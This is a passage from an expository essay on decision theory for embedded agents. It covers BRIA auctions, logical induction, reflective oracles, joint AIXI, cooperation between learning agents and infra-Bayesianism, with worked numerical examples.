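must have a limit of zero or less, or at least stay below any positive number from some round on.

The other requirement, coverage, concerns hypotheses that promise more than the agent's own estimate. The agent may turn down such a hypothesis a limited number of times without giving a reason. If it goes on turning the hypothesis down forever, it must also keep testing it, by taking the recommended option in some rounds. Let *M* be the set of test rounds and *h*<sub>t</sub> the promise in round *t*. The hypothesis's record is

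$$\sum_{t \in M,\; t \leq T}(r_t - h_t)$$

and over the rounds in which the agent rejects the hypothesis, this record must fall without limit.

Each requirement is easy to meet alone, but meeting both is demanding. An agent that always estimates 0 never overestimates, whatever it chooses, and if an agent always estimates 1, no hypothesis can promise more. But if some hypothesis reliably delivers the 0.6 it promises, coverage forces the agent's estimates up to at least 0.6, and the ban on overestimation then forces the agent to earn that much.

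### An auction among hypotheses

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that BRIAs exist by constructing one. Every hypothesis has an account, which starts at zero and which they call its wealth. In each round:

1. Every hypothesis bids its promise or its wealth, whichever is smaller.
2. The agent takes the option that the highest bidder recommends and adopts the winning bid as its estimate.
3. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward.
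4. Every hypothesis receives a small allowance. One suitable choice is 1/(*n* · *i*²) for hypothesis *i* in round *n*.

A hypothesis that delivers less than it bids loses wealth, which limits its later bids. Because the winner pays its bid rather than its full promise, it can't go into debt.

The allowance gives failed hypotheses another chance. Since 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, each hypothesis can eventually build up enough wealth to bid high again. Because the allowance per round shrinks toward zero, it also limits how much the agent can overestimate. Wealth enters the auction only through allowances and rewards, so the bids can't exceed the rewards by more than the allowances paid out so far. Over 10,000 rounds, the allowances for an infinite list of hypotheses add up to about 16, so the agent's estimates can be too high by at most 0.0016 per round on average.

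### The auction by hand

Suppose there are only two hypotheses. Hypothesis 1 promises 0.6 and delivers 0.6. Hypothesis 2 promises 0.9 but delivers 0.5. Both bid 0 in the first round, and hypothesis 1 wins the tie. It pays nothing and receives 0.6 plus an allowance of 1, so from then on it can always afford to bid 0.6. Hypothesis 2 has to save up:

| Round | Bid of hypothesis 1 | Bid of hypothesis 2 | Reward |
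|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 0.571 | 0.6 |
| 7 | 0.6 | 0.613 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 0.6 | 0.536 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.595 | 0.6 |
| 11 | 0.6 | 0.620 | 0.5 |

In round 7, hypothesis 2 stakes everything it has and gets back only 0.5. It then needs another 0.1 in allowances before it can win again. This takes longer each time because the allowances shrink, and the round number grows by a factor of about 1.49 from one test to the next. The next tests come in rounds 17, 26, 39 and 58. In the first 10,000 rounds the agent tests hypothesis 2 18 times, most recently in round 7,122. It loses 0.1 on each test, for a total of 1.8 out of a possible 6,000. If hypothesis 2 had won the opening tie, there would have been 22 tests.

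If hypothesis 2 had delivered 0.9, its first test would have left it with a wealth of about 0.94. It would have bid 0.9 in round 8 and won every round after that.

Hypotheses further down the list take much longer to get tested. The tenth receives a hundredth of the first's allowance, and it can't outbid hypothesis 1 until its allowances total more than 0.6. That takes about 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> rounds, or two billion years at a billion rounds per second, even if it would deliver 0.9 every time. An allowance of 1/(√*n* · *i*²) also satisfies the theory's conditions and reduces the wait to about 950 rounds. But the agent would then test the bad hypothesis 2 roughly 470 times in 10,000 rounds and lose about 47 in reward. Both agents are BRIAs, and the theory doesn't determine which allowance is better.

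### The digit of π and the adversarial offer

The theory doesn't specify how an agent should bet on a single remote digit of π, but it specifies what the agent must learn from a series of such bets. Suppose that in round *t* the agent can choose between a sure payment and one equal to the 2<sup>t</sup>th binary digit of π, and that it can't predict these digits better than chance.

One hypothesis always recommends the sure payment and promises exactly that amount. The payment always matches the promise, so the agent's estimates must eventually be at least as high as the sure payment. Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. The digit pays 0.5 on average, so this hypothesis's record rises in the long run, and the agent can't reject it forever either. The same argument works for 0.499 and any other promise below 0.5. A promise of exactly 0.5 would be harder to judge,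 because its record would rise and fall like a gambler's winnings at fair odds.

The agent's estimates must therefore approach the sure payment or 0.5, whichever is larger, and its average reward must match those estimates. If it can't predict the digits, it can achieve this only by almost always taking the sure payment when that payment exceeds 0.5 and the digit otherwise. For example, it learns to take a sure payment of 0.6.

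In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, a hypothesis that recommends the sure payment and promises 1/2 is always right, so the agent must come to earn 1/2 on average. Gambling always earns it 0, so it must nearly always take the sure payment. If we run the auction with an added hypothesis, numbered 2, that recommends the gamble and promises 1, the agent gambles in rounds 5, 34 and 249, once more around round 1,840, and not again in the first 10,000 rounds. The omniscient agent's contradiction doesn't arise, because the auction doesn't require the agent to know in advance what it will choose.

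Another possible standard for the agent is low regret, which compares its rewards with what other options would have paid. Oesterheld and colleagues reject this standard with a variant of Newcomb's problem. Let *p* be the probability that the agent takes option A. Option A pays 1/4 + *p*/2, and option B pays *p*/4 more than A. An agent that always takes A earns 3/4, but B would have paid 1, so its regret is 1/4. An agent that always takes B has no regret, since A would have paid the same, but it earns only 1/4, the lowest possible reward.

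### What the theory guarantees

The argument about the adversarial offer applies much more generally. Suppose that in every round a fast program can identify an option and a minimum amount that it is sure to pay. In the long run, a BRIA that covers all such programs will earn at least the average of those minimum amounts. If the agent can always walk away with a guaranteed payment, no trader can keep draining its money, though the agent may lose some before it learns.

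The same holds for options with random payoffs whose averages a fast program can compute. The agent eventually earns at least as much as the best of these options pays on average. When the only options are lotteries of this kind, it ends up choosing like an expected utility maximiser without calculating an expected utility. A similar guarantee covers payoffs that are determined but look random to the agent, such as those that depend on the digits of π.

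BRIAs also learn to take one box in a repeated Newcomb's problem, because the opaque box holds the million whenever they take it alone. This works only if the predictor foresees the agent's tests as well as its usual behaviour. If the predictor expected two boxes in a round where the agent tried one, the opaque box would be empty and an accurate promise of the million would look false.

A computer can run the auction. If every hypothesis needs at most a certain time per round, the whole agent needs more only by a factor that can grow as slowly as the designer likes, because it starts with a few hypotheses and gradually adds others. But if a BRIA keeps facing real choices and keeps estimating less than 1, it cannot be as fast as all the hypotheses it covers. If it were, one of them could run a copy of the agent, recommend a different option and promise 1. The agent would reject this hypothesis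 forever without ever following its recommendation, so it would not cover it. A BRIA's guarantees therefore always concern hypotheses slightly less powerful than itself.

### Two BRIAs in one game

When two BRIAs play against each other, each is part of the other's environment. Consider a prisoner's dilemma that gives each player 0.7 if both cooperate and 0.3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the other gets 0. A player can guarantee itself at least 0.3 by always defecting. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that two BRIAs can settle arbitrarily close to any pattern of play that gives each of them more than it can guarantee itself, such as constant cooperation. Conversely, a BRIA that considers the simplest hypotheses gets at least its guaranteed amount in the long run.

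This seems to conflict with coverage, because "defect and get 1" promises more than cooperation yields. The agents in the proof test this hypothesis only in rare rounds when the other player also defects. The agent testing it then receives 0.3, so the hypothesis's record drops by 0.7 each time and the agents may keep rejecting it. Coverage doesn't require the tests to be representative. Promises protect a hypothesis from unrepresentative tests only if it can forecast its reward in the rounds when the agent tests it.

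The theorem therefore shows that agents can cooperate if they are built for the purpose. It doesn't predict that two separately designed BRIAs would cooperate, and it also allows them to defect nearly all the time. By contrast, some standard learning methods, including those that minimise regret, always end in defection here.

### Logical induction

BRIA developed partly out of logical induction, a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats these probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents stands for a probability of 30%. A theorem prover slowly publishes results, while programs called traders buy and sell shares. The prices meet the logical induction criterion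 if no reasonably fast trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

This condition has many consequences. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) describes how proofs constrain the value of a trader's shares. Suppose the prover shows that at least one of two statements is true, without showing which. One share in each is then worth at least $1 in total. If the shares cost 30 and 40 cents, a trader can buy both for 70 cents and be sure of a profit, so prices like these can't last. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) use a similar argument in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* to show that every price settles down. If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever.

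If remote decimal digits of π are as unpredictable as they seem, the market comes to assign "this digit is a 7" a probability of about 10%. It can also price a statement that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. Buyers would profit if the price stayed well below 50 cents, because the statement would be true, and sellers would profit if it stayed higher, because the statement would be false. The theory requires traders to respond smoothly to prices, so they can't switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, and the price settles close to 50 cents.

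The algorithm in *Logical Induction* limits each trader's losses to a fixed budget and gives less weight to traders later in its list. BRIA's wealth limits and allowances serve much the same purpose, but BRIA keeps adding to the accounts. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm is too inefficient to be practical, that most of its guarantees hold only in the long run, and that it doesn't make decisions, including decisions about what to think about.

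### Bets on actions nobody takes

Oesterheld and colleagues considered an obvious way to turn logical induction into a decision procedure, which is to maximise expected utility using the market's prices. They rejected it because of a problem that Garrabrant had pointed out in 2017.

The five-and-ten problem shows what goes wrong. The agent uses market prices to estimate how much it will get if it takes the five or the ten. Suppose one trader owns most of the money in the market and bets heavily that taking the ten would bring nothing. The agent sees the resulting price and takes the five. The bet was conditional on the agent taking the ten, so it lapses, and the trader keeps its money and can make the same bet in the next round. The agent may take the five forever, even though the prices meet the logical induction criterion throughout.

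Forcing the agent to act randomly at times would expose the trader, but this fails in a variant of the problem. Suppose the agent also receives up to $100 extra, in proportion to the market's confidence that it will take the five. An agent that reliably takes the five gets $105, and one that reliably takes the ten gets $10. But the market can't predict random choices, so the extra payment is the same whichever bill the agent picks at random. The ten therefore always looks $5 better, and the agent learns to take it.

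In BRIA's auction, a falsely low promise about the ten can't keep the agent from taking it. A hypothesis that promises no reward for the ten only makes a low bid. Another hypothesis can recommend the ten and promise its true value, and the agent has to test that promise by taking the ten. The agent finds that the promise is accurate and, from some point on, can no longer reject it.

### How far the auction replaces the separate steps

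The ban on overestimation deals directly with the optimizer's curse. However many hypotheses compete, the agent's rewards don't fall short of its estimates on average in the long run, although its estimates may be wrong in individual rounds. The auction resembles shrinkage when it reduces a promise of 0.9 to a bid of 0.61 because the hypothesis has little wealth. But shrinkage can also raise an estimate, whereas the auction only sets an upper limit, which depends on past results and allowances.

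BRIA does explore, since it takes options that its most reliable hypothesis doesn't recommend. In the worked example, with an allowance of 1/(*n* · *i*²), the number of times it tests the bad hypothesis grows logarithmically with the number of rounds, much as the number of times a bad option is tried does under upper confidence bounds. This rate comes from the designer's choice of allowance, not from a calculation of what a test is worth. A prospector who knew that each site's yield was fixed would dig once at the bad site and never return. Under the auction, the agent digs there seven times in the first 100 rounds, including round 87, when it has little time left to use anything it learns.

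The comparison with budgeting is the loosest. The allowance does act as a budget for overestimation, because it caps the total. But the agent takes one option per round instead of equalising marginal returns, and its hypotheses' wealth only measures how much it trusts them. The designer sets the time limit beforehand, so the auction doesn't decide how long to think. The agent runs every active hypothesis in every round, and slow programs bid on the same terms as fast ones. The agent isn't penalised for computation unless the rewards already account for it.

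### A long run with no future

BRIA's main guarantees apply as the number of rounds goes to infinity, so they can't be used to predict how an agent with 100 days of supplies will do. The tenth hypothesis's wait shows how slow learning can be. Oesterheld and colleagues accept this limitation in exchange for generality. A boundedly optimal program is usually very hard to find, whereas their auction works for any list of hypotheses that a computer can generate.

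The guarantees concern the distant future, but the agent judges each round by that round's reward alone and ignores the effect on later rewards. Suppose the prospector can get 0.6 by digging or 0.9 by selling his mule, and that without the mule he will never get more than 0.3 again. If a hypothesis recommends the sale and promises 0.9, the reward matches the promise exactly. The later losses don't count against the hypothesis, and an agent that sells the mule and then gets the most it can each day can still be a BRIA.

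Coverage also doesn't protect the agent from traps. If a hypothesis keeps recommending a deadly shaft and promising a reward of 1, the agent can't permanently reject it without entering the shaft. A designer can leave such hypotheses off the list only if they already know which options are deadly.

### Later work

In *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025) propose markets that could remove the restriction to one round at a time. They place BRIA alongside older systems in which small programs bid for control of a learning agent, such as John Holland's classifier systems and Eric Baum's Hayek machine. In one of the paper's designs, the winning program pays its bid to the program that previously had control.

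Suppose digging a tunnel earns nothing on the first day and 1 on the second, while panning the river earns 0.3 a day. Under BRIA's rules, a hypothesis that recommends the tunnel can accurately promise only 0 for the first day, so it loses to panning. In the market, a program that can use the finished tunnel would pay up to 1 to take over, so the program that starts the tunnel can afford to bid far more than 0.3. In equilibrium, bids reflect all the reward still to come. This doesn't show that a market will reach equilibrium, and the paper presents its designs as research ideas and reports no experiments.

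*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) starts from different foundations. Its agent maximizes the lowest expected reward consistent with its beliefs, rather than the average under a single probability distribution. This is meant to help the agent cope with environments that are missing from its hypotheses or that depend on its policy. The paper cites a 2021 result by Bell and colleagues that agents which learn a value for each action can't settle on a policy that stops looking best once they adopt it. Taking one box in Newcomb's problem is such a policy, because an agent that expects the million to be there also expects to gain an extra $1,000 by taking both.

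Meulemans and colleagues obtain cooperation more directly than BRIA's theorem about games does. Their agents treat their own choices as evidence about what similar agents will do, so an agent playing the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy expects the copy to cooperate if the agent itself cooperates. A prior that favours simple universes encourages this reasoning, since a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents. But the guarantee that the agents' predictions become accurate requires the true universe to be among the agent's hypotheses, an assumption BRIA doesn't need.

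Logical induction also remains in use as a theory of belief. *Math for AI safety* (2026) suggests that a program facing an unfamiliar program could use it to assign a probability to "the other program cooperates" while still searching for a proof. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) looks for a way to estimate a mathematical quantity from arguments about it, whereas a logical inductor relies on whichever algorithms have predicted well so far. Like a logical inductor, BRIA relies on track records, so it can learn that a hypothesis works without an account of why.

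## What the embedded view adds to standard decision theory

A statistician in 1970 would have recognised most of the prospector's arithmetic. Good had proved that information never hurts in expectation if getting it uses no resources, and had proposed penalising a chess program for its thinking. Stein and James had worked out shrinkage, and spending until marginal returns are equal was textbook economics. A sceptic can therefore say that embedded agency is a new name for bounded rationality. *Math for AI safety* notes that bounded rationality was how economists and game theorists responded to the standard theory's assumption of unlimited computing. On this view, Emmy is an expected utility maximiser whose thinking uses up time and fuel, and the standard rule works once we include both in the calculation.

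Defenders of the embedded view reply that some of Emmy's problems aren't about the resources she uses. She may know what she is about to do, which makes it unclear what would happen if she did something else. She is unsure of facts that follow from what she knows, though the probability axioms require her to be certain of them. Her hypotheses may also not include the true one, and Bayes' rule can't add it.

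The sceptic's claim can be so loose that it is true of any agent. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, points out that we can describe any behaviour as maximising expected utility if we may choose the utilities afterwards. Suppose someone swaps an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot, and the carrot for an apple, paying a penny each time. We can still describe her as maximising expected utility if we say that she likes bananas best at noon, carrots at one and apples at two. So the claim that Emmy maximises expected utility "once we count the costs" is informative only if we fix the costs and utilities before we see what she does. The calculation for the prospector passes this test, since it implies that he should study for a day only if he starts with more than 61 days of supplies.

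### Sorting the steps

| Step | Does expected utility cover it? |
|---|---|
| Decide how long to think | Yes, if the agent treats the result of a calculation as unknown |
| Pay for a survey | Yes, once the agent counts the survey's cost |
| Correct noisy estimates | Yes, by Bayes' rule, given a prior |
| Divide a budget | Yes, by equalising marginal returns |
| Guarantee that learning leads to the best policy | Only with a true hypothesis on the list, and only if mistakes are recoverable |
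| Guarantee accurate predictions of other learners | Only if their strategies are among the hypotheses |
| Bet on a remote digit of π | No, because the digit's probability must be 0 or 1 |
| Evaluate an action the agent is certain not to take | No, not without a separate account of counterfactuals |
| Think of a hypothesis that isn't on the list | No, because Bayes' rule only moves probability among listed hypotheses |

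The probability axioms require an agent to be certain of every logical truth, so a calculation from facts it already knows can't tell it anything new and has no value. Russell and Wefald avoided this problem by treating a calculation like a survey, with a result the agent doesn't know in advance, and by leaving the logic that determines the answer out of the agent's model.

This practical way to handle logical uncertainty is decades old, which supports the sceptic. But it doesn't specify how Emmy's confidence in one calculation should depend on her confidence in a related one, or what she should believe when she is halfway through a calculation. Logical induction addresses both questions, though its algorithm is far too slow to use.

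### Perfect players who can't predict each other

Self-prediction is a better test of the dispute because more computing power doesn't remove the problem. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) demonstrates this with the game Matching Pennies, in which two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins it if they differ.

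Suppose both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power, and each knows the other's code. If the first plays heads and the second foresees it, the second plays tails. But the first would foresee that and play tails too, so the second would change to heads. No pair of choices is consistent with both players predicting correctly. If each program ran the other to predict its choice, neither would finish.

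A halting oracle is an imaginary device that can tell whether any ordinary program eventually stops. A player with one could predict an ordinary program but couldn't, in general, predict another player that also has one.

Game theory's usual answer to matching pennies is that each player should choose heads half the time. To get that answer, a theorist first has to list the players and treat them as special, although real players are physical objects like any others.

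### Reflective oracles

Fallenstein and colleagues remove the contradiction with another imaginary device, the reflective oracle. It answers questions of the form "Does machine *M* return 1 with probability greater than *p*?", and *M* may itself consult the oracle. The answers must satisfy

$$P(M = 1) > p \;\Rightarrow\; O(M,p) = 1, \qquad P(M = 1) < p \;\Rightarrow\; O(M,p) = 0$$

where 1 means yes and 0 means no. If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer at random.

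That exception avoids the paradox. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program itself will return 1 with probability greater than one half, and then does the opposite. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always return 0, and the answer would be wrong. Always answering no fails in the same way. But if the oracle answers yes with probability one half, the program returns 1 with probability exactly one half, so either answer is allowed. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a single oracle can meet these conditions for all such machines.

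An agent can then choose between two actions with a single question. If their expected utilities, on a scale from 0 to 1, are *u*<sub>0</sub> and *u*<sub>1</sub>, it builds a machine that returns 1 with probability

$$\frac{u_1 - u_0 + 1}{2}$$

and asks whether this is more than one half, which is true exactly when action 1 is better. In Matching Pennies, let *q* be the probability that the second player chooses heads. Heads is worth *q* to the first player and tails 1 − *q*, so the formula gives *q*. The first player therefore chooses heads if *q* is above one half and tails if it is below. The second player does the reverse, so the only consistent solution is for both to choose heads half the time. The oracle's random answers provide the randomness.

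More generally, agents built this way always play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing strategy alone. Game theory already had this answer, and the agents use ordinary causal decision theory. The new result is that an agent can reason perfectly about a world whose other players are ordinary parts of it.

The oracle doesn't provide Emmy's counterfactuals, though. Fallenstein and colleagues assume the agent already has a machine that gives the outcome of each of its actions. Such a machine makes the five-and-ten problem trivial, but the hard part of the problem is building it.

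### Learning about other learners

A learning agent has to discover what other agents are doing, and Bayes' rule guarantees success only if their strategies are among its hypotheses. Economists call this condition a grain of truth. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that Bayesian players who meet it come close to a Nash equilibrium in a repeated game.

Giving every player a grain of truth is hard, and Meulemans and colleagues describe the difficulty as a loop. If Emmy's list lacks her rival's best strategy, she can add it, but this changes her beliefs and so her own best strategy. Her new best strategy may be missing from the rival's list, and when the rival adds it, the rival's best strategy may change too.

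*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses a reflective oracle to avoid this circularity. It constructs a set of strategies that includes every computable strategy and the best strategies for players who are unsure which member of the set they face. Agents that use Thompson sampling then approach a Nash equilibrium, even if they don't know the rules of the game at the start. The strategies are limit-computable, so a computer could at least approximate them.

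Reflective AIXI, a version of AIXI with a reflective oracle, is included among its own hypotheses, unlike the original. Wyeth and Hutter call it an "excellent (and perhaps underappreciated)" approach to embeddedness. They write that its main limitation is that it still assumes unlimited computing power.

Another limitation is that every agent must consult the same oracle. Suppose two drivers approach each other on a narrow road, and each can keep left or right. Both keeping left and both keeping right are equilibria. A shared oracle has already selected one, so the drivers never have to establish a convention. Meulemans and colleagues list this "precomputed consistency" among the limits of their theory.

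### Cooperation by proof

Löb's theorem, which led to the agent's mistake in the five-and-ten problem, can also help agents cooperate. *Math for AI safety* describes FairBot, a program that cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on a proof about the other's. Let *P* be the sentence "both FairBots cooperate". If *P* is provable, each program finds a proof and cooperates, so *P* is true. The proof system can verify this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it can prove *P*, and both programs cooperate.

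If FairBot's proof system proves only true facts about the programs, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. In the standard one-shot game, where the players can't read each other's code, defecting is always better. Game theorists were studying programs that read each other's code by 1988, before the work on embedded agency. A group that included Fallenstein and Christiano later developed the proof-based solution.

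### Joint AIXI

The simplest way to embed AIXI is to let it predict its own actions. Wyeth and Hutter call this variant joint AIXI, and an adversary can keep it from learning that its rewards copy its actions. Researchers had usually assumed that joint AIXI would fail, but apparently nobody had analysed it in detail.

An agent that predicts actions as well as rewards can come to favor a hypothesis that predicts rewards badly. Suppose hypothesis A predicts every reward correctly but treats the actions as coin tosses, while hypothesis B gives the actual action a probability of 90% and the actual reward only 60%. At each step, A assigns the observed action and reward a joint probability of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and B assigns them 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. After 100 steps, the odds have moved toward B by a factor of about 2,200, even though A is the better model of the environment. Joint AIXI has many more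 hypotheses, and one of them will usually combine the strengths of both, so the failure requires a sequence of actions that no program could generate.

Under the Solomonoff prior, the probabilities of the next symbol can add up to less than one, because some programs stop producing output. Normalising rescales them so that they add up to one. If they are 0.6 and 0.2, it divides both by 0.8, giving 0.75 and 0.25. This rescaling lets joint AIXI learn every deterministic environment. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the result extends to environments with random events, but the question is open.

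They also describe a mixture that includes the agent's actions in its hypotheses but weights each hypothesis only by how well it predicts the environment. This mixture predicts any environment AIXI can learn nearly as well as AIXI's mixture does, so it learns the copying pattern too. An agent therefore seems able to model its own actions safely if its success at predicting them doesn't determine which theory of the world it believes.

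The study is weaker evidence against AIXI than it may seem. AIXI's actions are harder to compute than anything in its hypotheses, which makes it difficult to prove anything useful about those actions, so Wyeth and Hutter assume an adversary.

### Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence

Meulemans and colleagues' *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (November 2025) is the most ambitious attempt to make an agent part of its own hypotheses. Earlier theories could justify cooperating with an exact copy, but in this paper the agents don't have to be told that they are copies.

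In one of the paper's examples, two identical agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and each cares only about the current round. Suppose a player gets 3 for defecting alone, 2 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect and 0 for cooperating alone. With these payoffs, an agent that treats its choice as evidence should cooperate once it is more than 50% confident that it faces a copy.

At first, both agents defect. Their matching choices are evidence that they are copies, because two unrelated players would be less likely to keep matching. Suppose each agent thinks that an unrelated player has a 10% chance of being a permanent defector, and that any other player has an even chance of giving up defection after each round. Its confidence then depends on where it started:

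| Rounds of joint defection | Chance that an unrelated player would still be defecting | Confidence in a copy, starting at 20% | Confidence in a copy, starting at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 20% | 5% |
| 1 | 55% | 31% | 9% |
| 2 | 33% | 43% | 14% |
| 3 | 21% | 54% | 20% |

Agents that start at 20% cooperate from the fourth round on. Those that start at 5% never get above about 34%, so they defect forever. A prior that favours simple universes gives some weight to copies, but perhaps not enough for the agents to cooperate.

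The main convergence theorem for repeated games assumes that everyone sees every action and that each agent knows its own payoffs. It also requires a grain of truth and a "grain of uncertainty", which keeps the agent from ruling out any of its own actions and so avoids dividing zero by zero. The agent also never has to ask what its program would have done if it had returned something else. Because the agent is unsure which program it is, it can treat each action as evidence about that.

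Under these assumptions, the agents settle into a state where each does what is best given its own beliefs, and those beliefs nearly match what happens. The beliefs can still be wrong about what would happen if an agent acted differently. The paper proves that for any deterministic policy in any environment, some set of beliefs makes that policy look best. For example, an agent might believe that departing from its habits would be strong evidence that it lives in a terrible universe. It would then never depart from them and never find out whether the belief was true. This is similar to the example of Emmy, who goes right only when a cosmic ray has damaged her.

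The sceptic can again recognise familiar parts, since Meulemans and colleagues describe their agent as a form of evidential decision theory. They add a set of hypotheses broad enough to include agents like the one using it, a property called the grain of truth. But these agents can't run on any computer, and Meulemans and colleagues expect practical approximations to lose that property. It is still unknown how much of the theory's benefit would survive, or how an agent could safely rewrite its own goals or decision procedure.

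### An agent that its world computes

Orseau and Ring, in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, go further and have the environment carry out all of the agent's computation. They build on Russell's bounded optimality, which scores a program on a given machine. In their model, the machine is part of the environment too, so other processes can slow it down, rewrite it or destroy it. The best initial program is

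$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi_1} V(\pi_1), \qquad V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\bigl[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\bigr]$$

Here π<sub>1</sub> is the program the designers write, up to some maximum length, and π<sub>t</sub> is whatever that part of the world has become by time *t*. The term ρ is the designers' estimate of how the world develops, *u* is the utility of the history so far, and γ<sub>t</sub> is the weight the designers give to time *t*. The formula has no separate limit on thinking time, because the environment determines how much computing the agent gets.

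Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that all follow one simple rule. The designers fill in a small square of cells, and the agent scores 1 for every step in which a certain pattern in that square, called the "heart", survives. Moving patterns called gliders may drift in and destroy the heart, so a good starting square might have to grow into something that detects gliders and avoids them.

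The formula has no term for a choice by the agent. After the first step, everything follows from ρ, and Orseau and Ring write that only the processes that define the initial program, such as its programmers, exercise genuine choice. The formula is in effect an ordinary expected utility calculation for those programmers, which supports the sceptic's view. Wyeth and Hutter's complaint that the model assumes too little to be a useful theory of intelligence also makes sense, because any arrangement of cells counts as an agent and nothing in the formula implies that a good one would have beliefs or compare options. Lewandowski and colleagues, who also model the agent as a computation inside its environment, get more specific results by adding the goal of continual learning.

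### What an embedded agent can care about

Savage's framework assigns utilities to the outcomes of complete states of the world. If a complete state specifies the position of every particle, an embedded agent would need to know physics before it could prefer anything. Some researchers therefore favour a version of decision theory that assigns utilities directly to the propositions an agent can consider, without requiring complete states.

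Vanessa Kosoy, who works on an alternative to Bayesian learning called infra-Bayesianism, objects that this isn't necessary. An agent's utility can refer to the world in whatever terms the agent starts with, such as people or gold. If the agent later learns microscopic physics, it gains a more detailed account of how those things behave. Learning about atoms needn't change the prospector's desire for gold.

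The reply is that human values may not fit any one description of the world. Someone may care about beauty that nobody observes, and it is unclear which part of the world that value refers to. A broader theory could also allow stranger preferences. Suppose pressing a button on day *n* is worth 1 − 1/*n*, and never pressing it is worth nothing. Waiting one more day is always better, but waiting forever yields nothing, so no policy is best. Kosoy considers such utility functions poorly motivated. Others would allow them because they don't want a theory of rationality to rule out something people might value.

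The sceptic has the stronger case on physics, because Savage's small worlds already let an agent ignore distinctions between states, and Bales notes that expected utility becomes manageable when the states are coarse enough. The harder question of what people value would remain even for an agent that stood outside its world.

### Hypotheses that leave things open

Infra-Bayesianism, which uses a worst-case rule for choosing, departs more clearly from the standard theory. Its hypotheses can describe some features of the world and leave others open, so the agent doesn't need a complete and true description of the world, only a true partial one.

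The agent in the earlier example thought a fair coin must land heads either 75% or 25% of the time, and lost ten cents on almost every toss. If it instead believed only that the chance of heads was somewhere between those figures, a one-dollar bet on heads with a ten-cent fee could have an expected loss of 60 cents, and so could a bet on tails. The agent would refuse both, which is right for a fair coin. But if the coin landed heads 75% of the time, the agent would give up an average of 40 cents per toss until it had learned enough to narrow the range.

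Critics worry that such an agent would be too timid to do much. If it can't rule out that an unusual experiment would destroy the world, it may avoid every unusual experiment. But its uncertainty needn't be total, because its prior can include more detailed hypotheses that experience supports. This reduces the problem of the missing hypothesis but doesn't eliminate it, because how well it works depends on which hypotheses the designer includes.

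### Does any of this matter for real systems?

*Embedded Curiosities* closes the series on which Demski and Garrabrant's survey is based, and explains why the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) studies these puzzles. MIRI hopes to put future developers in a better position to understand powerful AI systems. It worries that researchers are working with "the wrong basic concepts", because their idea of agency doesn't carry over to agents inside the world. The essay doesn't predict that a real system will fail by being "too Bayesian", or that anyone will write one in second-order logic.

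This makes the work hard to judge by its results. If a puzzle isn't meant to predict a particular failure, the absence of that failure isn't evidence against studying it. The essay also concedes that evolution produced human brains without any theory of these problems. Engineers might also succeed without one, though MIRI would prefer that they not have to rely on trial and error.

Bales gives another reason for doubt, which also applies to the standard theory. Company boards often decide by majority vote, which can make them prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Their companies survive in competitive markets anyway, perhaps because few rivals can exploit these circular preferences or because voting has other benefits. A capable AI system may likewise have better uses for its resources than perfect consistency. Bales suggests using several models of such systems, each as limited evidence, rather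 than looking for the single correct one.

Meulemans and colleagues see a closer connection to current AI. Large models learn to predict sequences that can include both their actions and their observations, and many deployed agents share an underlying model. These agents may therefore have good reason to expect similar behaviour from one another. But developers train such models by repeatedly adjusting them on batches of past data, while the theory requires exact Bayesian updating over a single lifetime. It is unknown whether a model trained this way can anticipate other learners as the theory's agents do.

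### What each side would have to show

To show that the embedded view adds nothing, the sceptic would need an expected utility calculation that Emmy could carry out, with its costs and utilities fixed in advance. It would have to give her sensible probabilities for the results of calculations she hasn't finished. It would also have to work out what would happen if she acted differently, using a description of the world that doesn't label her. For missing hypotheses, the sceptic could instead show that a large, ordinary set of hypotheses is good enough in the environments that agents actually meet.

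The strongest theorems from defenders of the embedded view concern unlimited computing power, shared oracles or the distant future. Defenders would still need to show that an agent using their theory does better than a well-designed bounded agent with the same computing power, in a reasonable time and on a problem that wasn't designed to show the theory's advantage.

One possible test uses the hundred delivery vans with the same route planner. Suppose crossing the bridge takes 10 minutes plus 0.2 for every van that uses it, and the detour always takes 20. If all the vans cross, each trip takes 30 minutes. If the planners learn gradually from traffic, about half the vans will end up using the bridge, and both routes will take 20 minutes. But a planner that treats its choice as the choice of all hundred would cross with probability one quarter, and the average trip would take about 18.8 minutes.

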